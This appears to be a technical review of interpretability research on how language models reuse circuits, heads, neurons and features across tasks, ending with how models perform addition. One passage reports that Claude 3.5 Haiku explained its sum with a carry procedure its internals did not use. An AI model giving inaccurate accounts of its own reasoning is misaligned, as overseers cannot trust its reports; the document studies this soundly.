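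The newer study traced the signals that pass between components in the multilingual model mGPT, using name prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, and grouped the prompts by the similarity of these signals. The main groups matched the prompt templates, and within each group the prompts separated by language. So one head can pass its information to another in every language but use a somewhat different signal in each. Changing the template can also change the connections. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* describes an earlier test in which the name circuit handled altered prompts using the same components but needed additional input connections.

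A user can also state the same task as an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") or through examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Earlier work found that the heads producing function vectors, which represent a task, were mostly different for these two styles. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found another group of heads that is largely the same for both.

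Yang and colleagues found attention heads whose outputs describe the task instead of giving its answer, and called them lexical task heads. They identified these heads by applying the model's final conversion into logits to each head's output separately, to see which words it favours. Some heads favour "cities" and "towns" on prompts about capitals, and some favour "opposite" and "reverse" on prompts about antonyms. On average across 17 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples.

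The criterion for counting a head was generous, requiring only that a single descriptive word appear among the head's top ten words on at least 10% of the prompts in a given style. Yang and colleagues wrote the lists of descriptive words themselves, but they found comparable heads using lists from several language models.

They also tested whether the heads do the same thing in both styles. They took a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't state a task, and patched in the heads' average outputs from either style. Outputs from the two styles raised accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not raise it, even though that task uses some of the same heads. The effect ranged from about 10% of performance on some tasks to 90% on others, so these heads are only part of how the model represents a task.

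This helps explain why a prompt's wording matters so much. Prompts that the model answered correctly tended to activate the lexical task heads more strongly, and amplifying the heads' outputs corrected some of the failures. Ambiguous examples could also activate the heads for a different task. A list of products and their producers that included "Hwasong-6: North Korea" tended to activate the heads for a product's country more and the heads for its producer less. In one case, the model answered "America" when the intended answer was the car maker Dodge.

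### Combining circuits, and learning one operation twice

If circuits are built from reusable parts, combining two circuits should sometimes produce an ability that neither has alone. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested this with ten operations on strings of symbols. "Copy" returns the string unchanged, "echo" repeats its last symbol, "repeat" gives the whole string twice, and "reverse" reverses its order. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on these operations and on combinations of them.

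Their circuits consist of individual activations inside the attention and MLP blocks, which is a much finer unit than a head. Each circuit is a mask m, with a 1 for every activation it includes and a 0 for the rest. If z is the natural activation and z̄ is its average over examples of the task, running the circuit means using

m·z + (1 − m)·z̄

A training procedure chose each mask so that the circuit's outputs stayed close to those of the full model while the mask stayed small.

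Some circuits could also do other tasks. The circuit for repeating a string copied strings correctly 90% of the time, but the copy circuit, the smallest of the ten, could not repeat any. That fits the idea that repeating involves copying plus something else. But circuits with a high overlap couldn't always do each other's tasks. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end had some of the largest overlaps, with about 60% of the smaller circuit in each pair contained in the larger. The reverse circuit still got only 1% of the swaps right.

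Mondorf and colleagues then merged circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either one. The numbers below show how often each circuit got a string completely right:

| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% |
| reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| both merged | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% |

The merged circuit performs echo, which neither of the original circuits could do reliably, but it almost entirely loses the ability to reverse a string. Modular parts should keep their function when combined. The merged circuit contains every activation of the reverse circuit, so having those activations is not sufficient for reversing a string. The additional activations may interfere, and everything outside the merged circuit stays at its average value from the repeat task. The full model also performs echo almost perfectly, so any large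 enough set of activations should manage it. The success on echo is therefore evidence of modular parts only if an arbitrary set of the same size would do worse.

Other networks showed much less reuse. In *Are Neural Nets Modular*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) also trained masks, but over a network's weights instead of its activations. They distinguished specialisation, which means using different weights for different operations, from reuse, which means using the same weights for an operation wherever it is needed. Their networks specialised but often failed to reuse a subnetwork for the same operation.

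For example, a network that receives two pairs of numbers through separate inputs and has to add each pair could learn one way of adding and use it for both. But then it would also have to learn to route each pair to the adder and each sum to the right output. Learning to add twice may be easier, and training that rewards correct answers does not by itself reward reuse.

By design, each head and MLP block in a transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so a mover head can copy a name from the second word or the twentieth without learning to do so separately. Nothing in the design makes two tasks use the same head, however, so the model learned to share the 25 heads that Merullo and colleagues identified. Two tasks could also share a head but depend on different weights inside it, which would count as reuse when comparing heads but not when comparing masks over weights.

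### Whether a shared head keeps its job

A head shared between tasks saves explanatory work only if what researchers learn about it in one task is also true in the other. Merullo and colleagues' mover heads largely meet this condition, since they copy what they attend to in both tasks. But one of them attends too strongly to the word "brown", which causes many of the model's errors in the colour task. Researchers could not have learned this by studying the head only on names.

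Lexical task heads are a harder case. Yang and colleagues found that head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct favours "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. Someone who studied the head only on capitals might call it a city head.

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) measures such changes using prompts about a small graph. Each prompt states whether there is an arrow from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. Under one instruction, the model must answer whether the path from A through B to C is complete, and under another, whether the direct arrow from A to C is present. Because the facts are the same in both prompts, any difference inside the model must come from the instruction.

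They studied five models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Falcon-H1. In each, they selected three heads at increasing depth, called H1, H2 and H3, and one later point in the residual stream. They pushed a head's output up and then down along a fixed direction, by two standard deviations each way, and measured what happened further on. The influence of part i on part j is

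I_ij = (z_j⁺ − z_j⁻) / 4

where z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are the positions of the later part after the upward and downward pushes, also in standard deviations.

Influence changed with the instruction in every model. In the smaller Falcon model, H1's influence on H3 more than doubled, from 0.011 to 0.024, when the question changed from the path to the direct arrow. H1's influence on the later point in the residual stream fell from 0.045 to 0.035. Only the instruction had changed, so a single number for H1's influence would be wrong for at least one of the tasks.

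Mohapatra and Bassett then changed the task without changing the prompt. They used two questions, whether Fact 1 was present and whether Fact 2 was present, and tested only Gemma and Qwen, which already answered both perfectly. They averaged the difference between the model's early activations under the two questions and added it to the activations on a prompt containing the Fact 1 question. They estimated this difference from graphs on which both questions have the same answer, so it should represent the question rather than the answer.

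The edit switched each model's answer to the one for the other fact on all 512 prompts where the two facts gave opposite answers. On all 512 other prompts, where the two facts gave the same answer, each model kept the correct answer. Random edits of the same size changed no answers.

The same heads now responded to a different fact. To measure this, Mohapatra and Bassett compared a head's output when a fact was present with its output when the fact was absent, and squared the distance between the two. For H3 in Gemma, the results were as follows:

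| | Response to Fact 1 | Response to Fact 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 16.4 | 0.2 |
| After the edit | 0.1 | 16.7 |

The head's sensitivities to the two facts had almost exactly swapped. H2 in Gemma and both heads in Qwen shifted in the same way, as did most heads in the later layers of both models. No single head was responsible for the new answer. Restoring either H2 or H3 to its original output reversed less than 2% of the change in the logit difference.

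"H3 carries whichever fact the question asks about" is a much better description of this head than "H3 carries Fact 1", because it covers both rows of the table and predicts the effect of the edit. It turns a background condition (here the question) into a variable, as Hitchcock and Woodward recommend. The head that favours "cities" or "companies" could perhaps be described in a similar way, as naming the kind of thing the task asks for. So when a head carries something different in another task, it may still be doing the same job, which was first described too narrowly.

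But describing a head's output isn't enough to predict its effects, because those also depend on how later heads respond. Mohapatra and Bassett tested this dependence by building response maps. They nudged H2 in two directions on a given prompt, recorded the change a_k in H2 and the resulting change b_k in H3 for each direction k, and combined them:

M = ½ · Σ_k (b_k · a_kᵀ) / ‖a_k‖²

For any other change d in H2's output, the map predicts a change of M·d in H3. They made one map before the edit and one after it. They then replaced H2's output with its output from a prompt that differed in one fact, and compared two predictions of what H3 would do, one using the map for the current condition and the other using the average of the two maps.

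| Model | Error if H3 is predicted not to change | Error with the averaged map | Error with the map for the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.041 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Qwen | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.100 |

Using the map for the right condition cut the error of the averaged map by 53.6% in Gemma and by 5.0% in Qwen.

In Gemma, a map that ignores the task does fairly well, reducing error by about 60% compared with predicting no change, but one that includes the task reduces it by about 82%. In Qwen, neither map describes the interaction between the two heads well, since even the better one reduces error by only about 19%. The small improvement from including the task in Qwen is therefore little evidence that its heads interact in the same way across tasks.

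The researchers built each map from measurements on the same prompt they used it for. The experiment therefore did not test the most useful kind of prediction, which would cover new graphs and instructions without measuring each prompt again. The researchers name this as an open question.

Another of their experiments shows how specific the conditions can be. They fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on graph questions and asked whether two arrows were both present. One arrow was missing, so it could affect the answer only if the other was present. They applied the same change to H2 with the other arrow present and with it absent. When the missing arrow could affect the answer, H3's average squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, as when it could not. In Gemma, however, the increase came from only one of the two arrows. For the other, the difference was slightly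 reversed once they subtracted the effect of random changes.

A single description can therefore specify what operation a shared head performs, provided that it includes the task as a variable. To predict the effect of editing the head, a researcher also needs to know which later components read its output and how strongly they respond in that task. Merullo and colleagues could predict the effect of their repair because they knew what the inhibition heads write and that the mover heads read it.

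## Measuring reuse: consistency, specificity and the size of the parts

The 78% overlap between the name and colour tasks would mean little if unrelated tasks overlapped just as much. Li and Subramani measured overlap across a more varied set of six tasks. Two are sets of multiple-choice science questions, one easy and one harder, which presumably need similar machinery. The others are adding two-digit numbers, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", completing a sentence with the right name, and answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage. They ran all six on five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

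Consistency is how far the same parts recur in the circuits for single examples of a task. Specificity is how much more a task's circuit matters to that task than to other tasks. Explaining how a model adds numbers requires both. If the parts change from one example to the next, there is no single circuit to describe, and if the circuit matters just as much to other tasks, describing it reveals little about addition in particular.

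### From single examples to a task's circuit

Patching every component separately on thousands of examples would take far too long, so Li and Subramani estimated the effects instead. They paired each prompt with an altered version that has a different answer, such as the same question with its answer choices in another order. Let a be a component's output on the original prompt and a′ its output on the altered one. Let g be the gradient, which is the rate at which the log-probability of the right answer changes as the component's output changes. The estimated effect of patching is

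(a′ − a) · g

If the output moves by 2 in some direction, and the log-probability falls by 0.3 for each unit in that direction, the estimate is −0.6. This is exact only if the effect is linear. One of their methods, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), therefore averages g over five points between the two prompts. The other, relevance patching (RelP), changes the rules for calculating the gradient so that the amount of credit for the answer stays the same as it passes back through the layers.

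Let C_i be the circuit for example i, which is the top 10% of components by score. The consensus circuit S_P contains every component that occurs in at least a share P of these circuits. The consistency score is the average share of an example's circuit that the consensus circuit covers:

Reuse@P = (1/n) · Σ_i |S_P ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

Suppose three examples have the circuits {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, C, E} and {A, B, F, G}. At P = 50%, a component must occur in at least two of the three, so the consensus circuit is {A, B, C}. It covers three-quarters of each of the first two circuits and half of the third, for an average score of 0.67. At P = 100%, only A and B qualify, and the score is 0.5.

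Choosing components at random would give a score of about zero. If the method picked a random 10% of the components for each of 1,000 examples, every component would appear in roughly 100 of the circuits and none would reach the 50% threshold.

To find out whether the consensus circuit matters, Li and Subramani set its outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They compared this with removing a random control set from outside the circuit, with the same numbers of attention heads and MLP blocks:

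necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If the intact model scores 90%, and removing the control set leaves 72% while removing the circuit leaves 27%, necessity is 0.5.

The specificity gap for a task is the drop in accuracy on that task from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop from removing the circuits of the other five tasks. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing each of the other circuits lowers it by 20, 30, 40, 30 and 30 points, the gap is 60 − 30, or 30 points. A gap of zero means that removing the addition circuit harms addition no more than removing another task's circuit does on average.

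### Whole components and single neurons

Li and Subramani repeated all of this with single MLP neurons in place of whole components. The results, with P at 50%, were almost a mirror image:

| Parts and method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
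| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

A task uses largely the same components from one example to the next, but removing them harms other tasks about as much as the original task. Few neurons recur across a task's examples, but removing those few harms that task far more than others. Replacing outputs with averages instead of zero gave the same contrast. The gaps between harm to the original task and harm to other tasks were 1.6 and 6.9 points for components, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

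The average gap of 5.4 points for components under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points. In the other three models, it is between −1.0 and 1.1.

Measured reuse also falls as the threshold rises. Under EAP-IG, mean component reuse falls to 60.8% when a component must appear in 85% of the examples, and to 38.5% when it must appear in all of them. Neuron reuse is effectively zero by the 85% threshold. The few neurons that pass the 50% threshold still matter a good deal. In Gemma-2-2B, the consensus circuit contains 2,242 neurons on average, less than 1% of the model's total, and has a mean necessity of 0.57.

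A model can show high reuse on a task it hasn't mastered. Li and Subramani also followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training on about 4 trillion tokens. With a 95% threshold, reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task, then fell to 0–26% for the rest of the main stage of training. During that stage, the model was still close to guessing on most of the tasks.

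### Why the component circuits overlap

Much of the overlap comes from MLP blocks, and in the Gemma models some of it is unavoidable because a circuit can include almost all of them. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks. A 10% circuit contains 24 components, and on addition examples an average of 23.7 are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks drawn from the same 26 must share at least 22. So when the scoring method ranks nearly every MLP block above nearly every head, reuse and overlap between tasks are bound to be high.

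The addition circuit in Gemma-2-2B contains 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, so the two blocks outside it are too few to form a control set of the same size. Any control is therefore a milder intervention than removing the circuit, and the necessity score probably exaggerates how special the circuit's blocks are.

A small specificity gap could also come from removing too much of the model. Removing 24 of 26 MLP blocks would presumably wreck almost any ability, so accuracy would fall to about the level of guessing whichever task the circuit came from, and the gap would be close to zero even if the circuits differed. Smaller circuits give a fairer test. When Li and Subramani limited circuits to the top 1% of components (about three in Gemma-2-2B), the addition circuit was specific in most models. At 5% and above, few component circuits were specific.

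The Llama and Qwen models have more heads, so their circuits can differ more. On average, the circuits for two tasks share 45–49% of their combined components in these models, compared with 83% and 88% in the two Gemma models. The specificity gaps under EAP-IG are still tiny, between −0.6 and 2.7 points, so Gemma's small number of components doesn't fully explain the lack of specificity.

Li and Subramani then separated the components that two tasks share from those that only one uses, counting only components that appear in every example. Removing the shared components caused the largest drop in accuracy on every task except addition. Removing components exclusive to one task generally harmed other tasks about as much as that task. For addition, however, removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and only 25% on the other tasks. Addition is the only one of the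 six tasks where the answer is a new number rather than a name, a truth value or the letter of an answer choice, which may explain why it needs its own components.

Boolean logic was an exception because removing a circuit can't do much harm to an ability that a model barely has. The models scored between 57% and 88% on a task where guessing would give about 50%, and Gemma-2-2B scored only 51% on the new examples.

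The name task is more puzzling because removing its consensus circuit of neurons left all five models' accuracy unchanged at 100%. A follow-up in Gemma-2-2B used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples again had no effect. However, removing the top 10% of features for each example separately lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, and a fall of 12 makes a name about 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. In this task, searching for recurring parts therefore misses the features that determine the answer.

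### Two ways to read the overlap

In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for the six tasks have between 55 and 62 components each, and 17 of these belong to all six. Fourteen of the 17 are MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and the other three are attention heads. The head in layer 4 gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, so it probably copies very little. The head in layer 15 attends more to the body of the prompt than 99.9% of the model's heads do. It gives 34% of its attention to the digits in an addition problem, 47% to the truth values in a Boolean expression and 47% to the names in a name prompt. The head in layer 9 divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and tends to pick out the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

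Li and Subramani offer two interpretations of overlap like this. The first is that circuit discovery has failed to isolate how the model does the task. A component that appears in every circuit may store general knowledge or keep the vectors in a usable form, in which case addition needs it only because every task does. They note that earlier studies, including the one by Merullo and colleagues, treated shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm without ruling this out. The second interpretation is that training produces general machinery, such as operations for retrieving and binding information, that helps a model handle new situations. The shared components would then be worth studying for their own sake.

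The right interpretation could differ between components. The head in layer 15 looks like general machinery, because one description ("attends to the words that the task depends on") seems to fit several tasks and would predict what the head does in a new one. But the only evidence is its attention on 16 prompts per task, and nobody has yet changed what it attends to and checked whether the answers change.

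Shared MLP blocks are weaker evidence of general machinery, because two tasks can use the same block for different computations. Superposition and the size of the blocks both make this likely, since a block has thousands of neurons and each task may depend on different ones. The neuron results are consistent with this. The circuits of the two science tasks share between 35% and 56% of their neurons, but no other pair of tasks shares more than 19%. However, two examples of the same task also use mostly different neurons, so low overlap between tasks is not conclusive evidence that they compute different things.

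The overlap that Merullo and colleagues found is harder to dismiss as something any two tasks would show, because their task about ranges of years shared far fewer components with the other two. They also used an explanation of certain heads from one task to predict an effect in another. Li and Subramani did not test their 17 components this way.

### How much the circuit depends on the method

To measure reuse, researchers assume that a task has a definite circuit. But in Li and Subramani's results, the choice of scoring method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two 24-component circuits that share 9 components score 9/39, or 0.23. Circuits found for the same task with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, also averaged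 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

Part of this disagreement may arise because the two methods measure different things. In Li and Subramani's set-up, EAP-IG estimates the effect of copying a component's output from the run on the altered prompt into the run on the original, while RelP estimates the effect of copying in the other direction. Heimersheim and Nanda showed that the two directions can give different results. But the scores for single components were also only weakly related (a rank correlation of 0.36), and RelP selected a much larger share of heads in the Gemma models. A researcher who reports that two tasks share some percentage of their components should therefore report whether another method gives a similar percentage.

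Changing the prompts can also alter a circuit's connections while its components stay the same, as happened with the name circuit. Li and Subramani compare only components and neurons, so their scores would not reflect such a change.

A deeper difficulty is that several circuits can explain one behaviour equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough that they could check every subgraph. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly, though some may be larger versions of others.

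Méloux and colleagues also tested explanations that start from an algorithm. XOR can be computed by combining "A or B" with "not both", or by combining "A but not B" with "B but not A". The two algorithms give the same answers but have different intermediate steps. For each algorithm, they searched for neurons that matched its steps, so that changing the neurons had exactly the same effect as changing the corresponding step. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in all, so even interventions did not determine which algorithm the network uses or which neurons carry it out.

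When more than one circuit explains a task, the number of parts it shares with another task can depend on which circuits a researcher finds. Suppose that {A, B} and {A, C} both explain one task, and {C, D} and {B, D} both explain another. A researcher who finds {A, B} and {C, D} will report no overlap, while one who finds {A, B} and {B, D} will report that the tasks share B, and neither will have made a mistake.

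A network with six hidden neurons is far smaller than a language model, and a task such as XOR on two inputs has few cases in which rival explanations could make different predictions. Larger tasks have more such cases, but they also have vastly more candidate circuits. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic response, which is to require only that an explanation predict behaviour or allow people to control it, even if it isn't unique. If two circuits support the same predictions on new inputs and under new interventions, either can be used to find systematic effects. The percentage of parts that two tasks share would then depend on the circuits chosen to describe them as well as on the network.

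### Stable circuits and generalisation

Consistency might also help predict how well a model will perform. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, starts from the idea that a model with finitely many parts can't have a separate method for every input length. If it uses a different circuit for each length, it must fail beyond some length.

To test this idea, Sun avoids deciding which parts are in the circuit and which are out. Every connection e gets a score instead:

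c(e) = average change in the model's performance measure when e is ablated

The full list of scores is called a soft circuit. Two soft circuits are similar if they rank the connections in a similar order. For example, ablating three connections might change the measure by 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 on short problems and by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on long ones. The sizes differ but the order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. A model is circuit-stable on a task if, for every way of grouping the problems that the researcher considers, the average correlation between the soft circuits of different groups exceeds a chosen level.

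Sun applied this to Gemma-2-2B, which has more than 79,000 connections when each head counts as four separate parts. Sun sorted addition problems into 64 groups by how many digits each number had, from one to eight, then linked every two groups with a correlation of at least 0.6 and found about five clusters. One contained problems with a longer first number, and another those with a longer second number. Problems that added a two-digit number to an eight-digit number fell into a different cluster from those that added a one-digit number to an eight-digit number.

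The model was also more accurate when the longer number came first, and swapping the lengths of the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%. If the model used the rule that a + b = b + a, we would expect similar accuracy in both cases.

At a correlation of 0.4, all 64 groups joined into a single cluster. Sun takes this as a sign that some components matter for arithmetic in general and that no two groups of problems use entirely separate parts. That conclusion is a little too strong, because clusters form through chains, so two groups can be in the same cluster without having much in common. For example, if group A correlates at 0.65 with B, and B at 0.65 with C, all three join the same cluster even if A and C correlate at only 0.1.

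Sun reports that stability also predicted generalisation on Boolean expressions and on questions about sports, and that asking a model to reason step by step could make its circuits more stable. The addition result is a correlation, and Sun calls the causal link only potential. A model could use two different circuits and get the right answer with both. A stronger test would be to measure stability on short problems, use it to predict which models will fail on longer ones, and then check those predictions.

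### Looking for better units

The trade-off in Li and Subramani's table might mean that heads, MLP blocks and neurons are the wrong parts to measure. Heads and MLP blocks may be too broad because they do several jobs, and neurons too narrow because each does only part of one. A feature, which can spread over many neurons, seems a natural compromise.

Li and Subramani's preliminary test of this idea was disappointing. They repeated their measurements on Gemma-2-2B with features from published sparse autoencoders, about 16,000 for each layer:

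| Unit in Gemma-2-2B | Reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 91–100% on every task | −0.2% |
| Features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |

Features were as specific as neurons but only slightly more consistent. Most of the improvement came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The feature circuits were about ten times smaller, so they give a shorter description of the same effect. Using four times as many features might have split broad features into narrower ones and reduced reuse further, but it made little difference on the three tasks that Li and Subramani checked. They tested only one model in this way, and an autoencoder's features only approximate what the model represents.

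Another approach is to train a model whose parts are easier to separate. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the model separately for each of several simple tasks, leaving a small circuit for each. Pruning for one task at a time favors small circuits whether or not the tasks share neurons, so a small circuit is not in itself evidence of reuse.

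Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided up a model's weights instead of its activations. Most of the team work at Goodfire or MATS, an AI company and a research training programme. Their smallest unit, a subcomponent, is the simplest possible kind of matrix, u·vᵀ. It measures how far the incoming vector points along v and writes that amount along u. If the measurement is 3, the output is 3u. Each weight matrix W is then a sum of subcomponents and a small remainder:

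W = Σ_c u_c · v_cᵀ + Δ

There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. Bushnaq and colleagues look for a sum in which as few subcomponents as possible are necessary at each token. They train a second network to give every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each position, with a penalty for high values. They then multiply each subcomponent by a factor anywhere between g and 1, so a subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact and one with an importance of 0 can be partly or fully removed. Another penalty applies if these changes alter the model's output.

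The changes have to be harmless in *any* combination. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to the logit for "her" and another subtracts 3. Removing either one alone shifts the logit by 3, so the method counts both as important. A cruder test that only removed them together would show no change, and both would seem unimportant. Since nobody can try every combination, training uses random combinations and also searches for especially damaging ones.

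Another penalty grows the more often a subcomponent is used. It discourages merging two unrelated jobs into one subcomponent, but it also discourages reuse, so the amount of reuse in the result depends partly on how heavily the researchers weight this penalty.

They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and a typical token needed 205 of them, or roughly 2%. The average subcomponent is therefore needed on about one token in 50, although some are needed far more often than others. When they allowed up to eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, under a slightly different count. For transcoders, a related tool that replaces MLP blocks with features, the number in use grew roughly in line with the number available. The stable count of subcomponents is encouraging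 for measuring reuse, because a method that keeps splitting parts can make reuse look arbitrarily low.

Some subcomponents extend across several attention heads. In the second layer, one query subcomponent is necessary on 96.7% of tokens. It works with one key subcomponent to make heads attend to the most recent tokens, and ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced that attention in every head that had shown it. It also works with another key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation and line breaks, to make heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. A researcher who counted only heads would see several heads with mixed roles and miss that they share one part that contributes to two operations.

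Bushnaq and colleagues compared two prompts. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and after "The prince lost", it gives "his" a probability of 0.512. They traced the subcomponents that each prediction needs and found 150 for the princess and 160 for the prince. The two sets share 95 subcomponents at the same positions, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.44. The shared ones include a pathway that detects the verb "lost" and promotes a pronoun. As expected, the pathway that carries the information that "princess" is female appears only in the graph for the princess.

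This measures reuse between two inputs, but they differ by little more than a word. Measuring consistency and specificity over 1,000 examples of several tasks would show whether subcomponents avoid the trade-off that affects components, neurons and features.

A search that didn't guard against damaging combinations found a much smaller graph for the princess prompt, with only six subcomponents. Running these six alone raised the probability of "her" to 0.895, and they also worked on "The lady lost". Running the princess prompt with the six from the prince's graph produced "his" instead. These predictable effects on more than one input would make it an excellent circuit by the usual standards. But when Bushnaq and colleagues switched on a damaging selection of the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, because the small graph had left out the parts that suppress rival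 answers. With the graph of 150, the same kind of attack reduced the probability only to 0.443.

The full decomposition has a similar weakness. A 20-step search for damaging combinations changed the model's output probabilities by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, but a 160-step search changed them by 25.3. Setting all the weight matrices to zero changes them by about 67. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness would be desirable, but given these results, many subcomponents seem to matter on tokens where the method rates them as unimportant.

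Bushnaq and colleagues also used one subcomponent to edit the model. It becomes active after the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its output direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. A standard fine-tuning method trained on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, it did better than the edit on the surrounding text but worse on text in general. They describe the example as cherry-picked, because they chose a behaviour that seemed to have a few subcomponents dedicated to it.

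## Addition: one shared procedure or many separate rules

A model that adds correctly might follow one general procedure, or it might combine many narrow rules that each cover only some sums. Its answers alone don't show which. Addition is a good test case because there are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, so researchers can record what a part of the model does on all of them and check a prediction over any class of sums.

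A model that memorised every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 separately would need 10,000 facts, and explaining how it produced one sum would not help explain the others. Someone adding on paper needs only a table of 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. The language models that researchers have examined do something in between.

### Two paths to one answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, computes 36 + 59. They replaced its MLP blocks with 30 million features and drew an attribution graph for this one prompt. The graph has two main paths, which run in parallel:

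| Path | What the features detect in the inputs | How they combine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | a number near 36, a number near 60 | near 36 plus near 60 | the sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | a number ending in 6, a number ending in 9 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | the sum ends in 5 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model doesn't have to carry a 1, because the estimate of 92 already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9. But the estimate must be within 5 of the true sum. If it were 88, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be too low by 10.

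The features that combine two last digits work like entries in a lookup table. Some intermediate step of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a simple unit adds a contribution p(a) from the first number to a contribution q(b) from the second, and switches on if the total is above zero. To detect every sum equal to 5, it would have to switch on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

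If both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the unit would also wrongly switch on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network has to detect particular combinations before it can represent the sum.

Anthropic's researchers tested the two paths by suppressing features, setting them to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing the features for approximate size weakened the estimate of size but left the last-digit path mostly intact. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" did the reverse, and the model answered 98, as we would expect if both numbers ended in 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The account correctly predicts which digit will be wrong, but not always what it will become.

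When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, so that description was wrong.

### The same feature in other texts

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, one observation starts at minute 6 and the previous ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model has to predict an end at minute 45. Another text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume was published in 1995, which is 1959 + 36, where 1959 is the year before the journal was founded. The citation contains neither 1959 nor a plus sign, so the model has to supply both that year and the operation.

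Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the feature does the same job in the citation by replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, the predicted year should change from 1995 to 1998, and it did. This effect is systematic because an account based on ordinary sums predicted a specific wrong answer in a bibliography. But this is a single citation. The researchers' graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say they chose their case studies from that minority. The feature can clearly serve different kinds of text, but we don't know how much of the model's arithmetic works this way.

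A sum is sometimes only an intermediate step, as in "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", where the model has to use 9 to reach the answer 27. In the graph for this prompt, the features for 4 + 5 directly promote the answer "9", but they also activate features that lead to 27 when the text shows that a multiplication is still to come. Predicting the effect of editing the addition features therefore requires knowing what kind of expression the model is completing.

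Other models also seem to reuse addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses one base-10 mechanism both for sums and for questions such as which month is six months after August. August is month 8, so the mechanism would give 14, which the model presumably converts into February. A separate mechanism for months would wrap around after 12 and never represent 14. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on modular addition used the same circuit whether the numbers appeared directly or as the values of variables.

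### A bag of heuristics

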